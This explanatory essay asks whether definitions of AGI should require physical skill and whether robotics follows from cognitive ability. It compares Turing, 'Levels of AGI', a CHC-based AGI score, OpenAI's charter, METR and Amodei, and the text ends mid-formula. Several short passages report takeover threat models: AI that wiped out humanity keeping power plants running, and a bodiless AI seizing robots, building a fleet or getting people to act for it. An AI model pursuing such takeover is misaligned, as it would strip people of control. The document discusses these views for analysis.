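# Whether definitions of AGI should include physical skill, and whether robotics would follow from general cognitive ability

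## What AGI definitions must decide about bodies and robots

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. People disagree about how much breadth is required, including whether it must cover physical skill. Some would call a machine an AGI once it could do any cognitive task, meaning a task whose result does not depend on moving a body or objects, such as writing, planning or proving a theorem. Others would also require it to do useful physical work in unfamiliar places, such as a stranger's kitchen. The two groups can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is an AGI.

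AGI has never had one agreed meaning. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, a co-author of that paper, coined it independently in 2001. The AI evaluation group METR notes that Gubrud was writing about international security and had in mind systems that could be used in place of human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI", compared nine prominent definitions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* counted 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI, one of which is AGI.

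People can argue about whether AGI already exists without disagreeing much about the machines. In early 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that it does, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, had just rejected a similar suggestion about Claude Opus 4.5, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine. Cotra also thought the term "AGI" was too vague to be worth arguing about much.

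Early ideas of general machine intelligence included physical skill. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was clear that robots would go on struggling with objects. Machines had turned out to be good at much that people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at much that people find easy, such as folding laundry, a pattern known since 1988 as Moravec's paradox. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right, the definitions narrowed partly for convenience, and not only because of any theory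 of what intelligence is.

Today's definitions treat physical skill in four ways. Some deliberately exclude it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but not motor skills or touch. Others don't mention it. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without specifying whether that includes physical work such as plumbing. Others assume the AI will be given a robot body. Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin would call an AI an AGI if, once loaded into a robot body, it could keep civilization going after all humans had vanished, Coinlive reported. Still others require a physical task. The "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter an unfamiliar home and make a pot of coffee.

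*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that the choice to include or exclude physical skill is never neutral, because anyone who ranks mental tasks above physical ones is judging which tasks are valuable. That seems right, but a judgment about what to count as AGI doesn't predict what machines will be able to do. Similarly, leaving parallel parking out of a driving test does not imply that drivers will soon learn to park, or that they never will. Forecasters have to be more careful about the definition, since those who answer Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) are predicting when the question's specific requirements will be met.

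### Body, controller and fleet

"Robotics" covers several things that can arrive at different times. A working robot needs a body, made up of a frame, sensors, and actuators (the parts that produce movement, such as the motor in an arm). It also needs a controller, the software that turns sensor readings into movements, which roboticists often call a policy. For robots to change anything outside a laboratory, there must also be a fleet, meaning enough robots in use.

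The fleet is the easiest of these to forget because software has no equivalent. A company can copy a program onto new machines almost at once, but somebody has to build each robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, while billions of people do physical work. Most buyers of humanoids wanted them for research or marketing, so even that small number overstates how much work the robots do. Robots could also be missing for reasons other than factory capacity. Cotra points out that people might keep building and maintaining power plants themselves after AI had become able to do it through robots, so the ability could exist without the robots in place.

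Telling a bad body from a bad controller is harder, because either can make the robot drop a plate. Teleoperation helps by having a person control the same body from a distance, in place of the software. If the robot then puts the plate away, the body was good enough and the software was at fault.

Robot bodies had passed this test by about 2009. In videos, Stanford's PR1, a prototype from about 2008, cleared a table, unloaded a dishwasher and delivered a beer. Hizook's *Willow Garage PR2 Robot Under Construction* reported never getting a satisfactory answer about how autonomous the robot had been, but the Stanford Personal Robotics Program's page states that a person was operating it. A year later, the research group Readybot had a prototype that could clear a kitchen table, load a dishwasher and paint walls. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant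 Robots* (2009), the robot worked partly by itself. When it met something tricky, such as a cabinet door, it sent a request to a human supervisor, who chose or edited a prepared script, wrote a new one, or took over completely. These are the developers' own demonstrations and tell us little about speed or breakages, but they suggest that robot arms were already good enough to clear a table.

For the same reason, robot videos are unreliable evidence about controllers. When 1X launched NEO, a $20,000 humanoid for the home, people teleoperated the robot in large parts of the launch videos. It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* reports that many people felt betrayed. A commentator in The Robot Report thought 1X should treat the teleoperation as a selling point and market NEO as a way for people to do housework remotely: "Operators would provide the brains, while the robot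 provides the body."

Engineers also use teleoperation to make controllers. Stanford Engineering's *Meet the robot that learned to sauté shrimp* describes Mobile ALOHA, a robot that learns household tasks through its teleoperation rig, though it did not perform all the tasks in its videos autonomously. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a teleoperation interface called JoyLo, used it to collect demonstrations of whole-body housework, and trained a controller to imitate them. The controller then operated the robot during chores such as cleaning up after a party, which begins with driving to the dishwasher and opening it.

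A successful teleoperation test shows that a robot's body can do the job at least once, but not that its motors would last through a year of eight-hour shifts. A failed test doesn't prove that the body can't do the job, because the connection may have given the operator a poor view or no sense of how hard the gripper was squeezing.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AGI need not involve robots may mean any of the following.

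1. Physical skill is not part of intelligence.
2. Robotics will follow soon after cognitive AGI.
3. For the purpose at hand, physical skill does not matter.

Whether intelligence requires a body is a philosophical question, and recent papers disagree about it. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) defines intelligence by four traits: motivation, prediction of signals, an understanding of causality, and learning from experience. It accepts that symbols need grounding, which is a connection to some reality outside themselves that gives them meaning. But it argues that an agent can get this grounding by sensing and acting in a digital environment, without embodiment, or spatial presence in the physical world. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. Its main reasons are that the only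 agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that human behavior is continuous with the complex behavior of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees.

I don't think the argument from known examples is very strong. Everything we agree is intelligent also has a metabolism, yet few people conclude that an intelligent machine would need one. Needing a body to *become* intelligent is also different from needing physical skill to *count* as intelligent. A mind might have to learn about the world by handling it, then keep what it had learned after losing the use of its hands.

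Those who would leave physical skill out of the definition must still decide where the mind ends and the body begins. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill because they want to test the mind, not the quality of its actuators and sensors. But motor skill also depends on a controller, which is neither an actuator nor a sensor. A person with healthy hands can still be clumsy. Burnell and colleagues, who also set out to measure cognition, list the control of "a body or robotic actuators" as a cognitive ability, alongside producing text and speech. They treat it as execution, which they regard as at least partly separable from deciding what to do. So even people who want to measure only the mind have not settled whether motor skill is part of it. *Physical AI* (2026) avoids the question by using a second term, "Physical AGI", for a system that combines broad understanding with reliable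 action in the physical world, at a level comparable to capable humans.

The second claim, which we can call the assumption that robotics follows, is a forecast that AI able to do all cognitive work would soon produce robots able to do physical work, without a separate breakthrough by people. In a version on the blog Second Thoughts, highly capable robots arrive within a few years of AI that can handle most knowledge work. A reader asked how plausible this was, given that industries dependent on physical labor make up more than a quarter of US GDP. The author gave some reasons, including that such an AI could speed up work on robot software, but conceded that it was all "handwaving". Whether the forecast is right depends on how controllers learn, how good the robots' bodies are, and how fast factories can make them, so no definition of AGI can settle it.

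The third claim cannot be true or false until someone specifies the definition's purpose. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes three reasons for defining advanced AI: to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. A definition that suits one purpose may fail another. When the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" in the 1990s, the rules defined them by a fixed speed, and officials had to raise the threshold six times within a decade as chips improved. For Cotra, who studies whether AI systems could take over the world, physical work matters a great deal, because AI systems that wiped out humanity would need another way to keep their power plants running.

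Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, a health ministry might want to know how many care-home aides the country will need in fifteen years. It cannot ignore physical skill, because aides lift and wash people. If physical skill is no part of intelligence, but capable robots arrive forty years after AI has taken over office work, then only the claim about intelligence is true. If intelligence does include physical skill, and the robots arrive after two years, then only the forecast that robotics will follow soon is true.

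In the remaining case, physical skill does not matter for the definition's purpose, but the other two claims are false. A translators' union, for example, wants to know what will happen to its members' pay. The answer would be the same even if intelligence included bodily skill and robots took forty years to arrive.

### An expert that cannot clear the table

The definitions are easier to compare using an imaginary system that can do every remote job, meaning paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer, as well as an expert in that job. It can draft contracts, design bridges and answer the phones at a call center. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes to judge machines much as one would judge a remote worker who has a computer but no webcam, and this system would pass. But it cannot control a robot arm well enough to clear a kitchen table after dinner.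 It can identify that the glasses go in the dishwasher and the leftovers in the fridge, but it knocks over or crushes the glasses when it tries to move them.

The example assumes that a person could clear the table by teleoperating the same arm, so the missing part is a controller. It also excludes teleoperation from "every remote job". Driving a robot from a distance is itself a job that a person can do through a computer, so a system that did literally every remote job could clear the table that way.

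A definition of AGI that excludes physical skill still covers the desk work of a robotics engineer. A system might write control software, design grippers and plan experiments as well as any human specialist, yet not have produced a controller that can clear a table. Someone who assumes that robotics follows from general cognitive ability will expect it to produce one before long, while someone who rejects that assumption may expect a wait of decades. They could still agree about whether to call the system an AGI today.

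## Definitions that measure the mind and leave out motor skill

Many researchers would call the expert that cannot clear a table an AGI, because they think of intelligence as mental and handling glasses as physical. This idea is much older than the term AGI. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing's paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with an "imitation game", in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked the game partly because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". The players may boast about their strength, but the interrogator cannot ask them to prove it. Turing saw no more reason to penalize a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest than a man for losing a race against an airplane.

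These examples are about a body's appearance, strength and speed, not skills such as threading a needle, so it isn't clear whether Turing would have classed dexterity as physical or intellectual. In practice the game leaves it out, because nobody can show dexterity in typed answers. An interrogator could still ask how to carry a full tray through a crowded room, but that would test only what the machine knows about physical work, not whether it could do any.

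Turing also considered whether a machine would need a body in order to learn. He suggested that one way to build an intelligent machine is to build a simple "child machine" and educate it. Although it might have no legs or eyes, Turing thought this need not matter much. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Turing did not rule out a more physical approach, in which a machine would get the best sense organs money could buy and then learn English by having things pointed out to it. The alternative was to start with something abstract, such as chess, and he recommended trying both.

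### Why the body might not count

It seems natural to say that a program whose robot arm breaks is as intelligent as before and has lost only the means of using some of its intelligence, like a surgeon with two broken wrists. But if a definition of AGI required physical skill, the program might become an AGI when an engineer attached a good arm to its computer and stop being one when the arm's motor burned out, although nobody had changed its code.

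This is a good argument for leaving out the body, but the best-known statement of the position, "Levels of AGI" by Morris and colleagues, does not use it. The paper sets out six principles for defining AGI, the third of which is to focus on cognitive and metacognitive tasks rather than physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, for example by learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues hold that metacognitive ability is a prerequisite for AGI and that physical ability is not, though it makes a system more general.

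Under the third principle in "Levels of AGI", physical ability makes a system more general, but the paper's table of levels doesn't count it. The table ranks systems by performance and generality, so a "Competent AGI", for instance, must do at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. It defines a general system as one that can do a wide range of *non-physical* tasks, so a system that could also cook and clean would be in the same cell as one that couldn't.

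Morris and colleagues give two main reasons for the third principle. Most definitions already concern cognitive tasks (they mention Gary Marcus's test of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen as an exception), and AI's physical capabilities seemed to lag behind its other capabilities. Neither reason shows that physical skill isn't part of general intelligence. The lag only makes it convenient to leave physical skill out, because including it would delay when any system counts as an AGI. Their fifth principle is that tests should use real tasks that people value, which supports including physical skill, since people value many physical tasks, such as cooking and nursing.

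The fourth principle is more helpful, because under it a system should count as an AGI once it has demonstrated the required abilities, whether or not anyone has deployed it. By the same reasoning, even if the definition included physical tasks, a shortage of robots would not disqualify a system. A bad controller would, because a system that crushes the glasses whenever it picks them up lacks one of the required abilities.

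Morris and colleagues wrote that physical capabilities were lagging, but did not predict that these would catch up. They accepted that a system might need a body to learn some of the knowledge about the world that certain cognitive tasks require. If so, people who expect robotics to follow from cognitive AGI have the order partly backwards, because AI would need some experience of acting in the world before it could master all cognitive tasks.

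### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues specify mental abilities in more detail, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed to describe differences between people. The theory arranges these abilities in three layers. The top layer is a single general ability, the middle layer contains broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing, and the bottom layer contains many narrow ones such as induction. The theory comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on several others, researchers infer that the tests all draw on a shared ability. Patrick Kyllonen reports in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, written for the OECD, that the psychologist John Carroll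 used this method to analyze 460 datasets that researchers had accumulated over almost a century.

Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten abilities from the theory, each worth 10% of an "AGI score":

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
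- speed at simple mental tasks

A score of 100% means the system is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, in 2025, scored 57%, with 0% for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted all parts of the score equally to reward breadth, though they accept that other weights would also be reasonable.

A system could score 100% without moving anything except a cursor. Some of the tests come close to physical work. In one, the system has to identify the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, which requires understanding how to close the suitcase without actually closing it. Another measures "pointer fluency", for example by having the system draw as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds.

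Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition excludes kinesthetic abilities, which they attribute to "alternative frameworks" such as Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. A reader could easily conclude from this that CHC theory does not include bodily abilities.

Whether the theory includes motor abilities depends on the version. Carroll studied psychomotor abilities, which control the movements of the body, but none of the eight broad abilities in his 1993 model is a motor ability. Kevin McGrew, who later expanded the theory and is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, proposed adding psychomotor ability and psychomotor speed, as well as tactile, kinesthetic (sensing the position and movement of one's own body) and olfactory abilities. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, an article about aging federal judges, describes a recent diagram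 of the theory with 17 broad abilities, three of which, including tactile processing, are unconfirmed.

So Hendrycks and colleagues chose to leave out motor skill; CHC theory did not require it. The choice is not unusual. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, a meta-analysis, also counts 17 broad abilities in the theory but uses only nine. According to Kyllonen, critics think the theory already includes too many abilities with too little justification, which is a reason to prefer a shorter list. The US National Institutes of Health publishes a set of 100 tests that puts motor ability and sensation in separate categories from cognition. Even so, someone who started from McGrew's longer list could build an equally systematic definition of AGI in which a system that cannot clear a table would score below 100%.

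### DeepMind's longer list

Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 does count motor control as a cognitive ability. Burnell and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote "Levels of AGI", divide cognition into ten faculties. They place motor control under generation, which covers everything a system produces, from text to private thoughts. They list the acquisition of skills through practice as part of learning.

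In their framework, Burnell and colleagues describe seeing, hearing and text processing in detail, but mention touch, smell and the sense of temperature only briefly. They say these last three senses could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing, but that their importance for intelligent behavior is unclear. They suggest that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

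Taken literally, this framework is stricter than "Levels of AGI". Burnell and colleagues include motor control among the abilities that we should expect a generally intelligent system to have, and they say that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence. But motor control is only part of the generation faculty, so a system might lack it without lagging in generation as a whole. They leave open how to calculate a faculty's score, and the simplest method they mention is to combine the results of all its tasks. Excellent writing could then make up for terrible handling of objects. They also don't explain how to test the motor control of a system that has no body. When they list areas that badly need better tests, they name metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, but not movement. Motor control could therefore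 have little effect on any system's score.

Burnell and colleagues also face a software version of the burned-out motor problem. They recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users get the whole system anyway. They concede the odd result that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Anyone who accepts that result will find it harder to object to the idea that adding an arm makes a system more intelligent. The argument about Monday and Tuesday works only for people who want to measure the program by itself.

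### What disabled people show about intelligence

The most persuasive reason to leave physical skill out of a definition of AGI is probably that people can be intelligent without it. A person paralyzed from the neck down can still write a novel or argue a case in court. A definition of general intelligence that excluded such people would be a bad one, and it would be inconsistent to require physical performance from machines but not from people.

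The comparison with the imaginary expert is inexact, though. A spinal cord injury cuts the connection between the brain and the limbs, which is like unplugging a robot's arm. The expert's arm is plugged in and works well, since a person can use it to clear the table. A closer parallel is someone with healthy hands who has become clumsy because of damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. That person might also knock over the glasses and still be an excellent lawyer. The argument therefore still holds, because a person can have general intelligence even if their brain controls movement poorly.

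But the same argument applies to sight and hearing. Blind people and deaf people have general intelligence, yet Hendrycks and colleagues give 10% of the score to visual processing and 10% to auditory processing. Helen Keller would have lost most of those 20 points. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that they are describing the abilities of a well-educated adult, not the minimum needed for intelligence. That answer is reasonable, but it would also justify including motor skill, since most well-educated adults can do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

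Someone who relies on the argument from disability should therefore be willing to leave out sight and hearing as well. Turing's game leaves them out, since it is played entirely in writing. A definition that includes sight but not dexterity needs another reason for treating them differently.

### A clumsy controller is not a clumsy hand

Dexterity depends on the brain as well as the hand. When a violinist improves with practice, much of the change is in the brain, and a stroke can take away the ability to button a shirt while leaving the hand's muscles intact. Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of testing the mind, and not its actuators or sensors, therefore gives them no reason to leave out the brain's control of movement.

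Pointer fluency shows how hard it is to separate mental ability from motor skill. Drawing circles with a mouse is a motor skill for a person. Hendrycks and colleagues count such a skill when the system moves a cursor, but not when it moves an arm. Their definition therefore divides abilities by whether a system can use them through a computer, not by whether they are mental or physical.

A better defense would be that motor skill, though partly mental, is a specialized ability and not a general one. Nobody doubts the general intelligence of an adult who can't juggle. Some psychological evidence supports this view. *High-stakes psychomotor ability assessment*, a study of the airplane-tracking tests that armed forces use to select people, notes that researchers have not always agreed on whether psychomotor ability is cognitive, but reports that many lines of research suggest psychomotor and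 cognitive ability are largely independent. Psychomotor tests require more complicated movements than ordinary cognitive tests, and usually less high-level thinking.

By contrast, people who do well on one cognitive test usually do better than average on others, and Kyllonen reports that a general factor accounts for 30–70% of the variation between people on any given test. If reasoning skill is a poor predictor of how well someone can steer, steering may not belong to the same general ability.

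However, this evidence is about how people differ from one another, which limits what we can infer from it about machines. Almost every healthy adult can clear a table without breaking anything. Because this skill varies so little, it could hardly show up in a statistical method that compares people's scores, even if the skill took up a large part of the brain. The results also depend on which tests researchers choose. Kyllonen quotes Johnson, who helped develop a rival to CHC theory, as saying that factor analysis "spits back at us only what we put into it". The first intelligence tests consisted mostly of school tasks, along with laboratory tests of perception and memory.

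The word "specialized" also fits juggling better than everyday use of the hands. The same hands can clear a table, dress a toddler and repair a bicycle, jobs that have little in common. Hendrycks and colleagues do include some specialized abilities, since they give a small part of the score to judging music and keeping a beat.

Another option is to ask whether the machine could learn the skill, as we would ask of the adult who can't juggle. Murray Shanahan's definition, one of the nine that Morris and colleagues reviewed, describes an AI that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human can. If that range includes physical tasks, the expert that can't clear a table might still be an AGI, provided it could learn to clear one after a reasonable amount of practice with the arm. If it could never learn, its inability would look more like a gap in its general intelligence than a missing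 skill.

### What these definitions assume about robots

None of these definitions implies anything about whether robots will soon be able to do physical work. Turing's forecast was about conversation. He expected that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They list it among several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI.

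The definitions assume that we can judge a mind without watching it handle anything. This could be true even if minds need bodies to develop. Suppose a system misjudges whether a stack of plates will fall because it has never handled objects. If the tests are good, they will include questions that expose this error, and the system will score lower. Its developers might then have to train it in a robot body, but the definition of AGI would not have to change.

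## Definitions based on economically valuable or remote work

A definition based on work seems to avoid the question of whether dexterity is a mental ability. A customer who pays a plumber to stop a leak doesn't care how much of the job is thinking. OpenAI's 2018 charter took this approach, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The wording leaves open whether physical work such as plumbing counts, whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or pay, and whether a system must already be doing the work or only be able to do it. Morris and colleagues thought that defining AGI by economic value implies that someone must deploy the system, which might not happen for legal or social reasons unrelated to its ability. Deploying it for physical work would also require someone to build the robots.

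Morris and colleagues still placed OpenAI's definition in their table of levels, where they thought it best matched "Exceptional AGI", which means performing at least as well as 99% of skilled adults. The table covers only non-physical tasks, so the definition fits there only if OpenAI wasn't thinking of physical work. They defend that reading in a footnote, arguing that "economically valuable work" might seem to imply robotics, but that OpenAI shut down its robotics research division in 2021, which suggests it meant something else.

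### What OpenAI has said and done about robots

OpenAI had other reasons to stop its robotics research. In October 2019 it had shown a five-fingered robotic hand that could unscramble a Rubik's Cube, though the best version succeeded only 20% to 60% of the time. The company ended the research a year later, but this became public only in 2021, when cofounder Wojciech Zaremba mentioned it on a podcast. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, Zaremba said a lack of data had held the work back. He had also come to think that pretraining, in which a model first learns general features from a large dataset, gave "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'".

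These are reasons for taking a different route to AGI, and they don't settle whether a finished AGI would need physical skill. Zaremba added that a robotics company would have had a different mission and would probably have continued. That slightly supports the footnote, because it implies that building robots was not OpenAI's mission. But a company can want machines that do most work, including physical work such as plumbing, without thinking it should start with the physical work.

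A remark by OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, is better evidence for the same reading. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire* quotes Altman as believing that AGI could do "anything that you'd be happy with a remote coworker doing just behind a computer". The examples were learning to be a competent coder and learning to be a doctor. The second example only partly fits, because a doctor working remotely can read an X-ray but can't set a broken arm. Even so, "remote coworker" is hard to reconcile with a requirement to do physical work.

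OpenAI also left physical work out when it built a test of "economically valuable tasks". For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 US occupations and asked professionals to compare AI models' work with that of human experts. To choose the occupations, they had a language model label each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital, and kept an occupation only if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. They list the absence of manual labor and of tasks that involve communicating with other people as limitations of the first version. OpenAI probably left these out because other tasks were easier to test, not because it thinks they have no economic value.

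Meanwhile, OpenAI had gone back to robotics. Wodecki's *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown* (2024) described job listings for a team that would train models for other companies' robots. One partner, the humanoid maker Figure, left in February 2025 to develop its own AI. That month OpenAI opened a humanoid robotics lab, where staff were training a robotic arm to do household tasks. By January 2026 the lab had about 100 people collecting data, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026). Its sources called the work exploratory and not central to the company's mission. Ticong's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI's Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (2026) reported that Altman advertised more robotics jobs in May. By October the company was building its own humanoid. Altman thought its "brain" would be harder to make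 than its body, according to Parvez's *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (2026).

None of this came with a clearer definition. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI or mention robots. OpenAI's job advertisement *Operations Program Manager* describes the robotics team as "advancing toward AGI-level intelligence in dynamic, real-world environments". The writer may think that AGI could exist on a computer first and that the robotics team would then extend it to the physical world, but the wording of a job advertisement is weak evidence for this.

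In November 2026, OpenAI closed its robotics team again. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that the researchers had joined the main research team and the hardware staff had moved to product development. This time OpenAI said that it wanted to speed up robotics. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on Sora, a video-generation model that needs some implicit understanding of physics to make its videos realistic. They changed their minds when they found that general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra could be used directly to control robots. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI seemed to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". The official reason may not be the only one, since the company was also under pressure to cut costs after reportedly losing $10.9 billion on its operations in the most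 recent quarter.

If someone had applied the inference that Morris and colleagues drew from the first closure to this one, they would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had no interest in machines that do physical work. In fact, the company was hoping to show a humanoid to the public in 2027. What it did in 2026 rests on a forecast that general models will be able to run robots, and is not evidence of how it uses the word "AGI". Morris and colleagues may well be right about what OpenAI meant in 2018, but Altman's "remote coworker" is a much better reason to think so than the first closure.

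### Definitions that draw the line openly

METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions and possible impacts, defines the term as AI that can do "the vast majority of non-physical work" as well as an expert, even on complex projects that take months. This definition does not require physical skill. METR thinks one possible result of AGI is general-purpose robots able to do virtually all physical tasks, especially if AI takes over research on AI and robotics. Readers who disagree with this cautious forecast can still use the definition.

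Dario Amodei, the CEO of the AI company Anthropic, describes something more ambitious, which he calls "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats a definition from an earlier essay. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, has every interface available to a person working virtually, and can work by itself for weeks. Its developers can run millions of copies, each thinking and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

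Amodei's "powerful AI" has no body and exists only on a computer screen. It can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory even design robots or equipment for its own use.

Amodei defines powerful AI as having no body. Its ability to control existing robots can still be tested, and that requirement may be demanding. Amodei includes "remote operations" among the things that powerful AI does through its interfaces, and requires it to do all of them better than the most capable people in the world. Teleoperating a robot arm is a remote operation. Taken literally, then, the definition means that powerful AI could clear the kitchen table. The imaginary expert that crushes the glasses would not qualify, although it could still be an AGI in METR's sense. Amodei may have had something easier in mind, such as giving a self-driving car an address and leaving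 the steering to the car's own software.

The remark about designing robots is different, because it doesn't help anyone decide whether a system is powerful AI. If a system had every other property on the list but robots built to its designs didn't work, most people would conclude that Amodei had been wrong about what powerful AI could do, rather than that the system wasn't powerful AI. So this part of the definition is a prediction that a good enough engineer without a body could design useful robots, and the words "in theory" suggest that Amodei knows it is unproven.

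Because a prediction is hard to notice in the middle of a definition, a reader who accepts the definition for the sake of argument may also accept, without having seen any evidence, that robotics follows from general cognitive ability. Later in the essay, Amodei responds to the objection that AI without a body could not take over the world. He argues that it could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, and could also "accelerate robotics R&D or build a fleet of robots". This claim no longer includes the words "in theory", although building a fleet takes factories and materials as well as a design. Amodei also argues that an AI might not need a physical presence, because people often carry out the wishes of someone they have never met.

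Amodei's forecast of when powerful AI will arrive similarly moves from cognitive skills to a broader claim. He observes that AI systems get predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure" as developers add computing power and training tasks. He concludes that, if this continues, AI will be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years. That conclusion is reasonable enough if "everything" means every cognitive skill, but the evidence doesn't support extending it to physical work such as roofing.

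### Would a perfect remote worker do "most" work?

If the imaginary expert could do every remote job perfectly but couldn't do any physical task, it would be an AGI by METR's definition. Whether it would be one by OpenAI's definition depends on how much economically valuable work is remote.

In 2020, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Both figures are below half. If "most" means more than half, and we count whole jobs, a system that could do only remote jobs would not meet a definition of AGI that requires it to do most economically valuable work.

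But 46% is so close to half that the desk work in other jobs could make up the difference. Nurses write up notes and builders prepare quotes, and the system could do some of this work even though it could not do the rest of their jobs. The jobs that people can't do from home pay the other 54% of wages, so the system would reach half if it could do the work that earns a little over 7% of that pay (4 points out of 54). If we count jobs instead of wages, it would need to do about 21% of the work in the other jobs (13 points out of 63).

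The table shows the share of all US work that the system could do, depending on how much of the work in non-remote jobs is computer work that can be separated from the rest.

| Computer work in the other jobs | Share of all work, counting jobs equally | Share of all work, counting by wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 46% |
| One tenth | 43% | 51% |
| One quarter | 53% | 60% |

One tenth seems plausible, so the system probably passes if the count is by wages but fails if it is by jobs, unless office tasks take up a surprisingly large part of cooks' and cleaners' days. If "most" means something like "nearly all", the system fails either way. To reach 90% of wages, about four fifths of the pay in non-remote jobs would have to be for computer work.

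"Most economically valuable work" could also mean the work that is *most valuable*, though OpenAI probably didn't intend that. A system that could do only remote work would come closer to meeting the definition on this reading, because Dingel and Neiman's numbers imply that the average remote job pays about 45% more than the average non-remote job. It still couldn't replace surgeons, who are among the best-paid workers.

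The calculation inherits some problems from the estimate. People can do some jobs from home but not do them well there, such as teaching six-year-olds, as many parents saw in 2020. The charter also isn't limited to the United States, and Dingel and Neiman found that poorer countries have fewer jobs that people can do from home. Wages leave out unpaid housework and care, which have economic value and are mostly physical. Counting the whole world or unpaid work would reduce the system's share.

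Other considerations would make AI's share of work larger. When a boiler breaks, much of what the customer pays for is the mechanic's knowledge of what has gone wrong. An AI might diagnose the fault from a phone video and tell the householder which valve to turn, thereby doing the valuable part of a physical job. If such work is credited to the AI, its share of all work could rise well above half without a robot. On the other hand, thinking and handling are often difficult to separate. A nurse's notes record what the nurse noticed while washing the patient, so an AI that wrote the notes would still need somebody to wash and observe the patient.

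GDPval gives a more recent figure but doesn't replace the 2020 estimate. The 44 occupations that Patwardhan and colleagues chose pay $3 trillion a year, less than a third of US wages. The total for all digital occupations must be higher, because these are only the highest-earning ones in nine large sectors. GDPval also counts a whole occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks are, which can overstate the remote work in some jobs and miss the remote part of others.

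### What happens to wages if only remote work is automated

For someone worried about wages, what happens to the work a system can't do matters much more than whether the system counts as an AGI. In a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, AGI can do any human task given enough computing power, and workers' share of income falls toward zero as computing power grows. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) splits the tasks in this model into cognitive and physical ones.

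In both versions, people or computers can do any task, and the total amount done is

*human work + computing power ÷ α*

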